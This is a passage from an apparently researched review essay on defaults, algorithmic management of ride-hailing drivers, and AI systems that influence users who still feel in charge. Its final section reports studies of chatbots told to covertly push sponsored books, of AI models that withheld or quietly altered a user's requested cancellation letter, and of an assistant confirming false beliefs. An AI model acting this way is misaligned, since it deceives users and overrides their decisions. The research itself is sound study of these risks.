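Notices also have a practical weakness in that many people don't take them in. In the donation experiment, 47% of those who received a notice could not answer a question about it. Among those who could, 42.6% donated under opt-out and 35.2% under opt-in. This gap of about 7 percentage points is less than half the gap in the whole sample, but with about a hundred people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 20 points. Disclosure may therefore have weakened the default for people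 who understood the notice.

*Transparency and nudging*, an overview of this research, lists only one study of real choices in which disclosure made a default less effective. In that study, 62% of participants gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity without disclosure, and 50% did with it. Other experimenters found that some disclosure messages increased compliance. Informing people about a default may also have a different effect from getting them to think about it. *Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* reports that people in the G7 countries became less willing to be vaccinated, and less supportive of the policy, after thinking about automatic enrolment. The vaccination result concerns intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

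In *Defaults at Work*, Celis, Dirix and colleagues (2025) raised the adjustable desks in a Belgian government office to standing height every evening, so that employees found them that way in the morning. Cameras recorded people standing 4.93% of the time when nobody had explained the raised desks, and 11.25% of the time after an email had explained them. The increase may have little to do with transparency, because the explained phase always came second, and by then each desk also had a sign with a request to leave it at standing height as well as a disclosure. The photographs also can't show whether employees felt free to sit down.

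Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, described nudges to 1,518 people in the United Kingdom and asked whether they consented to being nudged toward a good choice. 437 refused. Everyone, including those who refused, then received a donation form with £2 marked as the default. Among those who refused, 66% kept the default, compared with 68% of those who consented. The researchers conclude that the default was equally effective in both groups. However, every version of the form had the same default, so the experiment can't show how much the default steered anyone.

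The last part of the experiment is more informative. The researchers told participants that they had been nudged, reminded those who had refused consent that this was against their wishes, and then let everyone change their donation. Only 7% of those who had refused wanted to change it, compared with 6% of those who had consented. This is close to the test of endorsement suggested earlier for the pastry buyer, in which people learn what prompted a choice and then reconsider it.

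Many of them nevertheless disliked how the decision had come about. On scales from 0 to 10, those who had refused to be nudged reported resentment about 1.3 points higher than those who had consented, and happiness about 1.6 points lower. Some of this gap probably existed beforehand, because people who refuse trust others less and may be less cheerful in general. To measure the harm of ignoring a refusal, the researchers would have needed a group whose refusal they respected. In a related result from Michaelsen's thesis, people thought worse of whoever had designed the choice when they learned about the default only after choosing. People can apparently be content with a decision and still object to the person who steered it, and a scale of felt autonomy does not measure that objection.

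### The Dutch donor register

A Dutch law that took effect in 2020 set a default for a decision with much higher stakes, organ donation. The government wrote to adults who had not recorded a choice. They could register as a donor, refuse, or leave the decision to relatives or a person they named. Anyone who didn't respond within six weeks got a second letter, and after another six weeks without a reply the government registered them as having no objection to donation.

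Wachner, Adriaanse and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 1,200 adults in 2021 for *Does default organ donation registration compromise autonomous choice?*, while the letters were still going out province by province. People who had received a letter and registered a decision rated their autonomy at 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those still waiting for a letter and 3.28 for those who had let the deadline pass and ended up with the default. This last group was also less satisfied with the decision and felt less competent to make it.

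This is the clearest sign that a default can go along with lower felt autonomy in real life, but it doesn't show that the default lowered it. People who leave official letters unanswered may already feel less in charge of such decisions. It is fairer to compare everyone who had received a letter with everyone still waiting, because who had received one depended mostly on where people lived. The people who had received a letter, 111 who responded and 52 who didn't, averaged about 3.74, slightly above the 3.62 of those still waiting. So there is no evidence that the policy reduced felt autonomy overall.

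Wachner and colleagues reasonably argue that an average like this can hide a minority who are worse off. The letters may have made 111 people feel more autonomous by prompting them to decide, and made 52 feel less autonomous. Or the 52 might have given low ratings anyway. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the letters arrived. About 80% of respondents also said they had registered before the law changed, compared with roughly half of all adults, so the survey probably missed many of the people most likely to ignore a letter.

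### What the flat ratings mean

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these findings. Michaelsen and colleagues give considerable weight to people's own judgments. Thaler and Sunstein promised that nudges would make people better off "as judged by themselves", and if people are the judges of their own welfare, it seems odd to overrule them about their own autonomy. Michaelsen and colleagues point out that participants who understood the notice, and had real money at stake, still felt highly autonomous. They also suspect critics of a double standard, because advertisements, habits and friends influence most ordinary decisions, and we don't usually tell people that those decisions were not their own.

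This is a good argument against calling contented people manipulated just because a form had a preselected option. But people can judge only what they are in a position to know. A participant who rates her control at 8 out of 9 is probably right, since she could have chosen any appliance. Nobody asked her whether the default steered her choice, though, and she would have had trouble telling, because she saw only one version of the form.

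The same researchers suggest that people may have an "autonomy bias", a tendency to see themselves as the source of their actions unless something strongly suggests otherwise. This would explain why autonomy ratings are high throughout and barely differ between formats. It also fits Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment, in which people claimed to have intended a stop that someone else had forced. Participants who were informed about the default gave the same ratings as everyone else, which seems to count against the bias, but a notice that defaults influence people in general lets readers assume it refers to others.

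A more direct test would be to ask participants how many green appliances they would have taken on the other form. Researchers couldn't check individual answers, but they could compare the average answer with the average number people took on that form. If the opt-out group said the format made no difference, when it had moved the average by more than three appliances, that would be strong evidence of bias. If the group's answers were about right and its members still felt autonomous, their judgment would be much more credible.

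A third view is that the default merely made it easier for people to do what they already favoured. Most people like the idea of saving energy or helping hurricane victims, and a pre-ticked box spares them some effort. They may also treat it as a recommendation. On this view, the autonomy ratings didn't change because people lost no autonomy. This would also explain why opt-out participants were slightly more satisfied with their choices than active choosers.

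The active-choice groups give us a way to check this. In the appliance experiment, people in this group had to answer yes or no for each green appliance, so saying yes took no more effort than saying no. If people already favoured the green appliances and only needed the effort removed, this group should have taken about as many as the opt-out group. They took 4.23, much closer to the opt-in group's 3.38 than to the opt-out group's 6.75. About three quarters of the difference between the opt-in and opt-out groups therefore went beyond what people picked when they had to answer. In the donation experiment it was about half. Ease can't explain that part, though some people may have taken the default as advice and sincerely changed their minds. Active choices are an imperfect measure of what people want, but a better one than choices made under a default.

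The evidence for this view is also weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the defaults in these experiments promoted something respectable, such as charity, the environment or helping a researcher. People who did the respectable thing felt more autonomous whichever form they saw, so approval of the cause may have raised the ratings. Cookie banners are an exception, because websites often design them to collect data that visitors would rather not share. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes two experiments, one with banners that steered people toward agreeing and one that steered them toward privacy. The designs that favoured privacy changed far more decisions, perhaps because people habitually agree to these requests whatever the design. In both experiments people reported little control over their personal data, but the researchers found no evidence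 that the steering caused this.

That pattern suggests that autonomy ratings may not expose even steering that benefits whoever set the default. But perceived control over personal data is broader than whether one click felt free, and it may already have been too low for a banner to reduce it much. A better experiment would use the same default twice, once to benefit a charity and once to profit the company that wrote the form, and test whether people feel less autonomous when the company gains.

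Even a perfect measure of felt autonomy would not settle some objections to nudges. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* separates the claim that nudges disrespect people's right to autonomy from the claim that they reduce people's ability to be autonomous. The first is a moral claim about how we should treat people. Psychologists can investigate the second, but not with a rating taken a minute after one choice. They would have to follow people who had lived with well-chosen defaults for years and test how well those people decide when a form has no default.

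## Ride-hailing drivers: many small choices inside rules set by the platform

The experiments on defaults mostly asked people how they felt about a single choice, shortly after they made it. Drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft make choices all day, and their income depends on them. They pick their own hours and can turn down a ride, but the company sets the fares and matches drivers with passengers, using software that makes most of the decisions a manager would normally make. Researchers call this algorithmic management.

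Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, spent seven years studying ride-hailing drivers. Her paper *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) argues that many people enjoy work that offers little security or legal protection because it constantly gives them small choices to make.

### Interviews and three years of driving

Cameron interviewed drivers and also worked part-time as one for three years around Washington, DC. Her sample grew and changed during the project, and published counts differ. A Knowledge at Wharton article about an earlier paper reports 63 drivers interviewed over five years. In Wharton's *When Your Boss is a Computer Program*, Cameron mentions following 100 drivers over three years. Either number is reasonable for learning how drivers understand their work, but not for estimating how many hold each view.

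The study was qualitative and did not use SDT's scales. A driver who told Cameron that he had a lot of choice might have meant that he was driving willingly, that he had options, or that his decisions affected his pay. Only the first is autonomy in SDT's sense. An advantage of interviews over ratings is that drivers can say which choices they have in mind.

| Stage | The driver decides | The platform decides |
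|---|---|---|
| Starting work | When to log on and off | Whether the driver's account stays active |
| Waiting | Where to wait | Which rides to offer, and to whom |
| Receiving an offer | Whether to accept it | What the passenger pays and what the driver earns |
| Driving | Which route to take, and whether to chat | How to monitor the trip |
| Afterwards | How to rate the passenger | How the passenger's rating affects the driver |

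Drivers have a lot of actual control over the items in the middle column. They have much less over those on the right, where they can refuse an offer but can't negotiate a better one. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, Cameron describes waiting three hours in the rain without a ride because of a system fault. Another driver was mistaken for someone else by the system and lost access to the app for three days, so he could not pay a utility bill. Neither could quickly get a person to fix the problem.

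### How small choices lead to consent

Ride-hailing software divides the job into small steps. A driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the system more than a hundred times, Cameron explains in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. In *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, an earlier version of the research, she found that this division let drivers choose more often, even though the software managed them closely. Each choice is narrow, but together they give drivers a sense of choosing how they work.

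She thinks this produces consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with the company's rules. The idea comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied how American factory workers in the 1970s came to cooperate with management. Consent in this sense describes workers' effort and attitude, and doesn't establish whether they agreed to their terms of employment in a way that would justify those terms.

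Some drivers follow the system's suggestions closely, hoping to benefit. Others try to manipulate it by switching the app on and off, using software that fakes their location, or declining several rides in a row to push up the price. One driver in a college town waited outside the dormitories on the day before Thanksgiving and kept declining trips to the airport, which normally paid $40, until he got one for $160.

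Cameron argues that outwitting the system also produces consent. The driver outside the dormitories earned four times the usual amount, but he also took a passenger to the airport and stayed online on one of the busiest days of the year. Keeping drivers online is one of the company's main aims. A driver who has just beaten the algorithm also has a good reason to come back and try again.

Her earlier paper describes two games that drivers play. In the relational game, they try to please passengers, for instance by handing out water and snacks, and track their ratings in the app. In the efficiency game, they try to earn the most money in the least time, and often keep their own records because the app doesn't show the information they need. Drivers playing the relational game tend to view the app favorably, while those playing the efficiency game tend to see it as an opponent, but both groups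 keep driving.

### Real choices that also serve the company

These choices have real effects. A driver can decide to stop work at three o'clock to collect a child from school, while naming a character in a maths game has no comparable effect. Drivers also told Cameron that they earned more than they had at Walmart or a gas station. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers* quotes her warning against concluding from the research that gig work is "all good or all bad".

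The choices also serve the company. Uber needs enough cars in the right places, but it rarely matters which drivers are in them, so it can leave each driver free to go home while using prices to influence how many stay. In the terms used for the museum visitors, individual drivers control their own hours even though the company influences the total.

It is harder to establish whether the small choices are why drivers like the job, because Cameron had no comparison group of drivers with the same pay and hours but fewer decisions. Some may enjoy the work because they like meeting people, which SDT would treat as relatedness, or because their other options are worse. Research on delivery couriers in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Bad jobs why do we enjoy them* offers some support for the second explanation but not the first, since delivery work is often isolating. Couriers sometimes rated the work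 above their previous jobs, especially if a manager had watched them closely there, and those who didn't depend entirely on deliveries for their income were more satisfied.

Other scholars doubt that consent is the right description. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that AI in the workplace mostly brings closer surveillance and opaque decisions rather than the kind of consent Burawoy found. Cameron's later work is also more critical of the companies. In *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) describe a "platform paradox", in which workers experience free choice while remaining under the platform's control. They cite advertisements such as Lyft's "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you", but also studies in which platform workers said they had less autonomy than they had expected. Researchers may disagree partly because they have talked to different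 workers.

### How much control drivers have over their earnings

Until 2023, Uber calculated fares in the UK from time and distance and took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It then introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay can vary independently from trip to trip. The driver sees the pay before accepting but doesn't see the fare.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined the effects in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, using records that 258 UK drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

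| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged on and available, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

The first row fell by 14% and the second by 3%. Dividing the first by the second suggests that drivers had a job for about 60% of their time online before the change and 53% after it. Roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving. Drivers blamed the waits on Uber recruiting too many new drivers, which costs the company little because it doesn't pay for waiting time.

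This limits the value of the freedom that drivers most often praise. A driver can decide to work on Friday evening, but how much the evening pays depends on how many others do the same and how many drivers Uber has admitted. Binns and colleagues report that drivers hesitate to turn down a poorly paid trip because they expect somebody else to take it. If they all refused together, they might well raise the price, but each driver has to decide alone when the app offers a trip.

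Among the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The drivers whose hourly pay did not fall had accepted a somewhat larger proportion of the trips they were offered. Perhaps Uber's system favours drivers who accept more trips, as many drivers suspect, or perhaps drivers who get better offers have less reason to refuse. In either case, these records show no sign that drivers generally earn more by being selective.

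Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips could predict pay, using models with more than 60 facts about each trip. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about which trips pay well may no longer help them.

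That conclusion is probably too strong. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024, so some of the old patterns evidently persisted. Uber also changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, which might have made that year's data a poor guide. And a model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well (0.89), which suggests that the new system has patterns drivers could learn, although no driver has data comparable to the researchers'.

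Uber rejected the findings (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025), and the unchanged mean in the table supports Uber's statement that its average share stayed at about 25%. The drivers had signed up through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more complaints than most of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of other changes at the time, such as in passenger demand. But Uber clearly no longer takes a fixed share of each fare. On some trips it keeps more than half the fare, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid.

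The American figures are more striking but come from only three drivers. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, describes how Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analyzed 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. The drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and about 60 cents after pay cuts in 2019. By 2026, Uber's average share had passed 50% in many US cities.

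According to *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (Chemello, 2026), Uber attributes the rise to insurance costs, which it deducts before calculating its own share. Sherman checked this on 100 nearly identical trips by one driver along the same 60-mile route. Uber reported insurance and operating expenses of $13.75 to $50 per trip. These expenses didn't depend reliably on the time or day, but they were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. One would expect this pattern if part of the reported expense were just the money left over after paying the driver.

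Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The claimant alleges that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. It is evidently connected with the group that recruited drivers for the Oxford research, so the lawsuit does not independently support those results.

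### Whether the feeling lasts

By the time Cameron interviewed them, many drivers had worked enough shifts to know they had no say over fares or dispatch. The Berkman Klein Center's *How micro choices and games motivate gig workers* (2024) quotes her as saying that they still felt they made "important, strategic choices that influenced the outcomes they achieved". Novelty can't easily explain this feeling in experienced drivers, whereas it could in a single laboratory session.

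The study lasted seven years, but that doesn't mean each driver felt in charge for that long. Cameron, Conzon and Lam cite research showing that the typical driver stays on a platform for less than six months. Drivers who felt powerless were presumably more likely to quit, which would leave a researcher talking mostly to the contented ones. It is reasonable to conclude that a sense of choice can last for years in some people who have little control over their pay, but nobody knows what share of drivers this applies to.

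Drivers' feeling of autonomy also seems to depend on the rules staying tolerable. Binns and colleagues held a workshop with 15 UK drivers a few months after dynamic pricing arrived. One said that drivers had agreed to the change "because we do not have any other option". Another described rejecting two trips, getting no more offers, and wondering whether the system was ignoring him. He felt he had better accept the next trip whether it suited him or not. He had the same right to decline as the driver outside the dormitories, but he was deciding under what Moller and colleagues would call pressure.

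The workshop involved different drivers in a different country, and nobody had measured how autonomous they felt before the change, so it can't show that dynamic pricing took away a sense of choice they previously had. It does show that the freedom to decline trips can feel like a tactic to one driver and a trap to another, depending on what they believe the company will do next. Uber's chief executive gave drivers some reason to wonder about that when he told investors in 2024 that the company was matching trips to drivers partly according to their past behaviour.

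Drivers see the results of thousands of decisions, which may help them detect steering better than someone who fills in a form once, but they also need to know what to compare those results with. After Uber removed passengers' fares from its weekly earnings reports, some drivers asked passengers directly, and one learned that a woman had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. Around the end of 2024, it began showing drivers its average weekly share in the app, but this average doesn't reveal its share of any particular trip.

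Another driver recalled that when he complained about the difference between the fare and his pay, Uber replied that he had seen the upfront price and accepted it. His acceptance shows that he preferred the trip to waiting for another one, but not that he agreed to Uber's share of the fare, because the offer didn't list that share.

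## AI systems that influence decisions while users feel in charge

Drivers who suspect an app is influencing them can compare experiences with other drivers, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice does so in private and rarely learns what it would have recommended under different instructions. Researchers can find out by changing only the instructions. When they did this with shopping assistants, writing assistants and simulations of a person's future self, people's choices and opinions moved in the direction the researchers had set.

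Some of these studies found that users didn't notice the influence, others that users liked the system, and a few that users felt in control. None of these findings implies another. A shopper can miss a sales pitch and still feel hurried into buying. She can like a chatbot because it saved her an hour of browsing, regardless of whose interests it served. She can also know that it earns a commission, take its advice anyway, and regard the choice as her own. Only a report that the choice felt willing and self-endorsed is evidence of felt autonomy, and researchers have collected the least evidence of this kind.

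### Choosing a book with a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experimenters randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so people choosing by chance would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

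The search page and one version of the chatbot simply listed the sponsored books first. In three other versions, the experimenters told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide its intent. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

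| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, compared with the same chatbot without that instruction. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to this version reported any bias. Nobody can tell which individuals it steered, but even if it steered everyone who reported bias, at least 12% of the group picked a sponsored book because of the persuasion and noticed nothing. If steered people were no more likely than others to notice, the figure would be about 27%. The chatbot that hid its intent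 moved choices by 13.8 points, and 14.6% of the people who talked to it reported bias, so the same calculation can't rule out that everyone it steered noticed.

Some reports of bias may reflect general suspicion. The published figures imply that about 12% of people on the search page also reported bias, although placing sponsored books first had little or no effect there.

The chatbot's methods may help explain why so few people noticed. It praised sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics that best predicted whether people chose one were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Shoppers can discount such praise, but it's harder to notice a lack of enthusiasm for a book they know nothing about. This evidence is correlational, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation.

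People who used any of the four chatbots were more satisfied than people who used the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them. This was true even of the chatbot that didn't try to persuade, so people seem to have liked having a conversation, whether or not it steered them. Salvi and colleagues don't describe measuring felt autonomy, so the experiment shows strong steering, limited awareness and higher satisfaction, but not that the shoppers felt the choice was their own.

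Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer from this that the persuasion created genuine conviction. That is a generous reading, since most people in every group preferred the dollar. After the experimenters revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. Most of those who had kept a promoted book still kept it after the disclosure. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so someone could keep one as a bargain without endorsing how they came to choose it. Letting participants exchange it for a different book would have been a better test.

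The warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps some people knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books and were happy to follow it. Others may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

Awareness did not protect people in an earlier experiment either. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot that favoured one book led 36% of participants to change their choice. Despite the title, 61% of participants in one version of the experiment correctly guessed that the chatbot was trying to steer demand, and the steering still worked on people who had guessed its direction.

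### Talking to a future self

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied more personal decisions in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. Their experiment involved 192 people aged 18 to 28, each weighing two options for the coming year, such as law school or medical school. The researchers built talking avatars that looked and sounded like each participant 30 years older and spoke as if they had lived with one of the options. A comparison group only imagined their futures.

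Participants who met one future self shifted toward the option it had taken, while those who met one for each option shifted in both directions. Another group also met a future self who had followed a third path, which the system had devised from the participant's stated goals. This group was more likely than the comparison group to adopt a new option. The outcome in every group was the decision participants stated straight after the conversation, so it isn't known how many later enrolled anywhere.

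Unlike many of the book buyers, these participants evidently sensed some influence, since those who found the avatars more persuasive were more likely to change their decision. Participants who began with a stronger sense of agency, meaning a general belief that they could set goals and keep working toward them, were also more likely to change it. But someone with that belief can still feel pushed into a particular decision, so we can't tell from it whether the new choice felt like the participant's own.

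The third path is harder to judge than a sponsored book. The system gave participants an option they hadn't considered and could freely ignore, which is reasonable for an adviser. But it also made its suggestion vivid by using the participant's own face and voice, which most advisers can't do.

### Opinions that arrive while writing

A writing assistant can influence people without appearing to argue with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and some had one that suggested text against it. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's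 *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

Members of the same team then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) again found that people's views moved toward the assistant's and that most people were unaware of it. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even in people who hadn't accepted the suggested text.

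Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that, in the version of the study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change. A person may keep an opinion after a warning without having considered and endorsed it. Someone who has spent several minutes composing reasons for a view can't discard them as easily as she could remove a preselected tick from a form, and she may no longer know what she would have thought without them.

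Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant. The interviewer replayed each session on screen so participants could say what they had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. Suggestions usually arrived after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out their own ideas. The writers then judged whether they agreed with a suggestion and, if they did, built on it. They did not notice the influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

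Users were right that they could edit the post, and because anyone could have written a different sentence, they had a lot of actual control over the final version. But the assistant had already changed what they wanted to write, so it could steer them without reducing that control.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. When a suggestion raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the final post, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The randomized experiments are better evidence that the assistant changes opinions. The interviews are better evidence of felt control, but nineteen interviews can't show how common that feeling is or whether the writers who felt most in control were the ones whose views had changed.

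### Keeping the final say over a letter

Book buyers and writers at least made the final choice themselves. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) argues that making the final choice isn't enough when people delegate a task. Someone who approves a letter written by an AI assistant decides whether to send it, but may not control the decision that the letter carries out.

Yang tested this with 360 American adults, who each played an investor in a startup. They worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After another backer withdrew $6,000, all 360 chose to withdraw their own money and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. For one group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not mention the change. In four other groups, the assistant questioned the decision,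 openly resisted it, or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its opinion first.

In the first group 53 people sent a letter, and in the second 52 did. But 45 of those 52 sent the suspension letter, so only seven carried out the decision they had asked the assistant to put in writing.

Participants who received the altered letter rated the assistant 2.37 out of 7 for trying to change their mind, compared with 2.57 in the group whose assistant simply obeyed. The averages were between 3.90 and 4.60 in the four groups where the assistant raised the matter openly. Every letter sent in those four groups was a genuine cancellation, although a drawback of the open approaches was that only 47% to 61% of people sent anything. People therefore felt more pressure from assistants that raised the matter openly and followed their instructions than from the one that replaced their decision, as one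 would expect if the ratings respond to pressure that people can see.

The people who sent the wrong letter could have stopped it. The full text was on their screen, and anyone who asked for a withdrawal letter instead received a corrected version. Yang did not ask participants what they thought the letter said before they sent it, so we don't know how many overlooked the change and how many decided a suspension was acceptable. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 afterwards gave suspension as their final intention and 11 still wanted to cancel.

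Those 11 seem to be clear cases of lost control, but the results from the obedient assistant's group make them harder to interpret. In that group, 26 people said at the end that they wanted a suspension, yet at least 19 of them had just sent a cancellation, since only seven people in the group had sent nothing. People's stated intentions were evidently unsteady whatever the assistant did, perhaps because the investment was fictional. Comparing the letters with the original instruction is safer. By that standard, 88% of one group and 12% of the other sent what they had asked for. Yang did not measure felt autonomy, but did measure confidence in the decision, which did not differ reliably between groups.

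The scripted change was plausible. Yang also took six AI models through a long conversation with a simulated company founder, who discussed a stock-market listing, decided against it, and asked for an email telling the board that the company would stay private. In 90 runs, the models wrote that email nine times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote an email that only paused or delayed the listing 36 times. The scenario deliberately set a new instruction against everything said before it, so these figures don't measure how often assistants fail to carry out a user's decision in ordinary use.

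### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest analysis of ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Accuracy is an important addition to what SDT questionnaires cover, because nobody can tell that a belief is false from how it feels to hold it.

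Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users. In some, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that they were under surveillance. In others, it told users that their partner was a narcissist, or wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three types appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

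The researchers then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when the transcript suggested that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had acted against their own values or made a judgment that wasn't really theirs. The method partly explains this last result, because the classifier often identified such cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

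A thumbs up shows that a person liked a conversation, but it doesn't show that they felt autonomous or missed the influence. Some users plainly knew they were handing over decisions, since they wrote things like "tell me what to do". Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as disempowering in itself, and under SDT people can also depend on others willingly. The ratings don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful answer. Users who rate conversations may also be unusual, but the pattern was similar across subjects, so it can't be explained simply by people who ask about breakups being more grateful than people who ask about software.

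These conversations also differ from the experiments because there is no sign that anyone wanted the users to believe in a conspiracy or send a particular message, so the influence wasn't steered toward a chosen outcome. Users' approval could still push a system in a harmful direction if its developer trained it on their ratings. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. Picking answers this way barely changed how common disempowering ones were. That is less worrying than the thumbs-up data alone would suggest, but it means that this sort of training wouldn't remove the problem.

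### Slight control, empty control and timing

Researchers had known for some years that people are more willing to accept an automated system if they can adjust it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between using an algorithm's forecasts and their own. People were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even by only a couple of points, and allowing larger changes made little difference. Those who could change the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

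This control was real but slight, which benefited the participants because the algorithm forecast better than they did. The experiment shows that a small amount of control can lead people to accept a system, whether or not they should. Acceptance also differs from felt autonomy, since a person may use an algorithm willingly or only because the alternative is worse.

*The Illusion of Control*, by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, tested settings for a social media feed, some of which had no consistent effect on what people saw. Users were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

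This seems to conflict with the lottery experiments of Klusowski and colleagues, in which choosing a number rarely made people think they could influence the draw. The results probably differ because people know how a lottery works, whereas a user can't easily check whether a feed has become more relevant. Settings can work as a placebo when their effects are hard to verify, as they are in much AI software.

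Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared ways of sharing control with an AI system. They gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles that required clearing a path for a red car. One group had no help. Another could press a button whenever it wanted the system to make some moves. People in the third group decided before each puzzle how long they could sit idle before the system stepped in, and how many moves it would make. Time and help both cost money, so participants had a reason not to rely on the system too much.

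The button and timer groups got similar amounts of help, about 24 and 21 moves respectively in each puzzle where they used it, and made similar progress. Yet the timer group rated the system as more helpful (5.05 out of 7, compared with 4.08) and rated the quality of its help higher (4.78, compared with 3.80). Luo and colleagues conclude that how help arrives affects people's attitudes separately from how much help they get.

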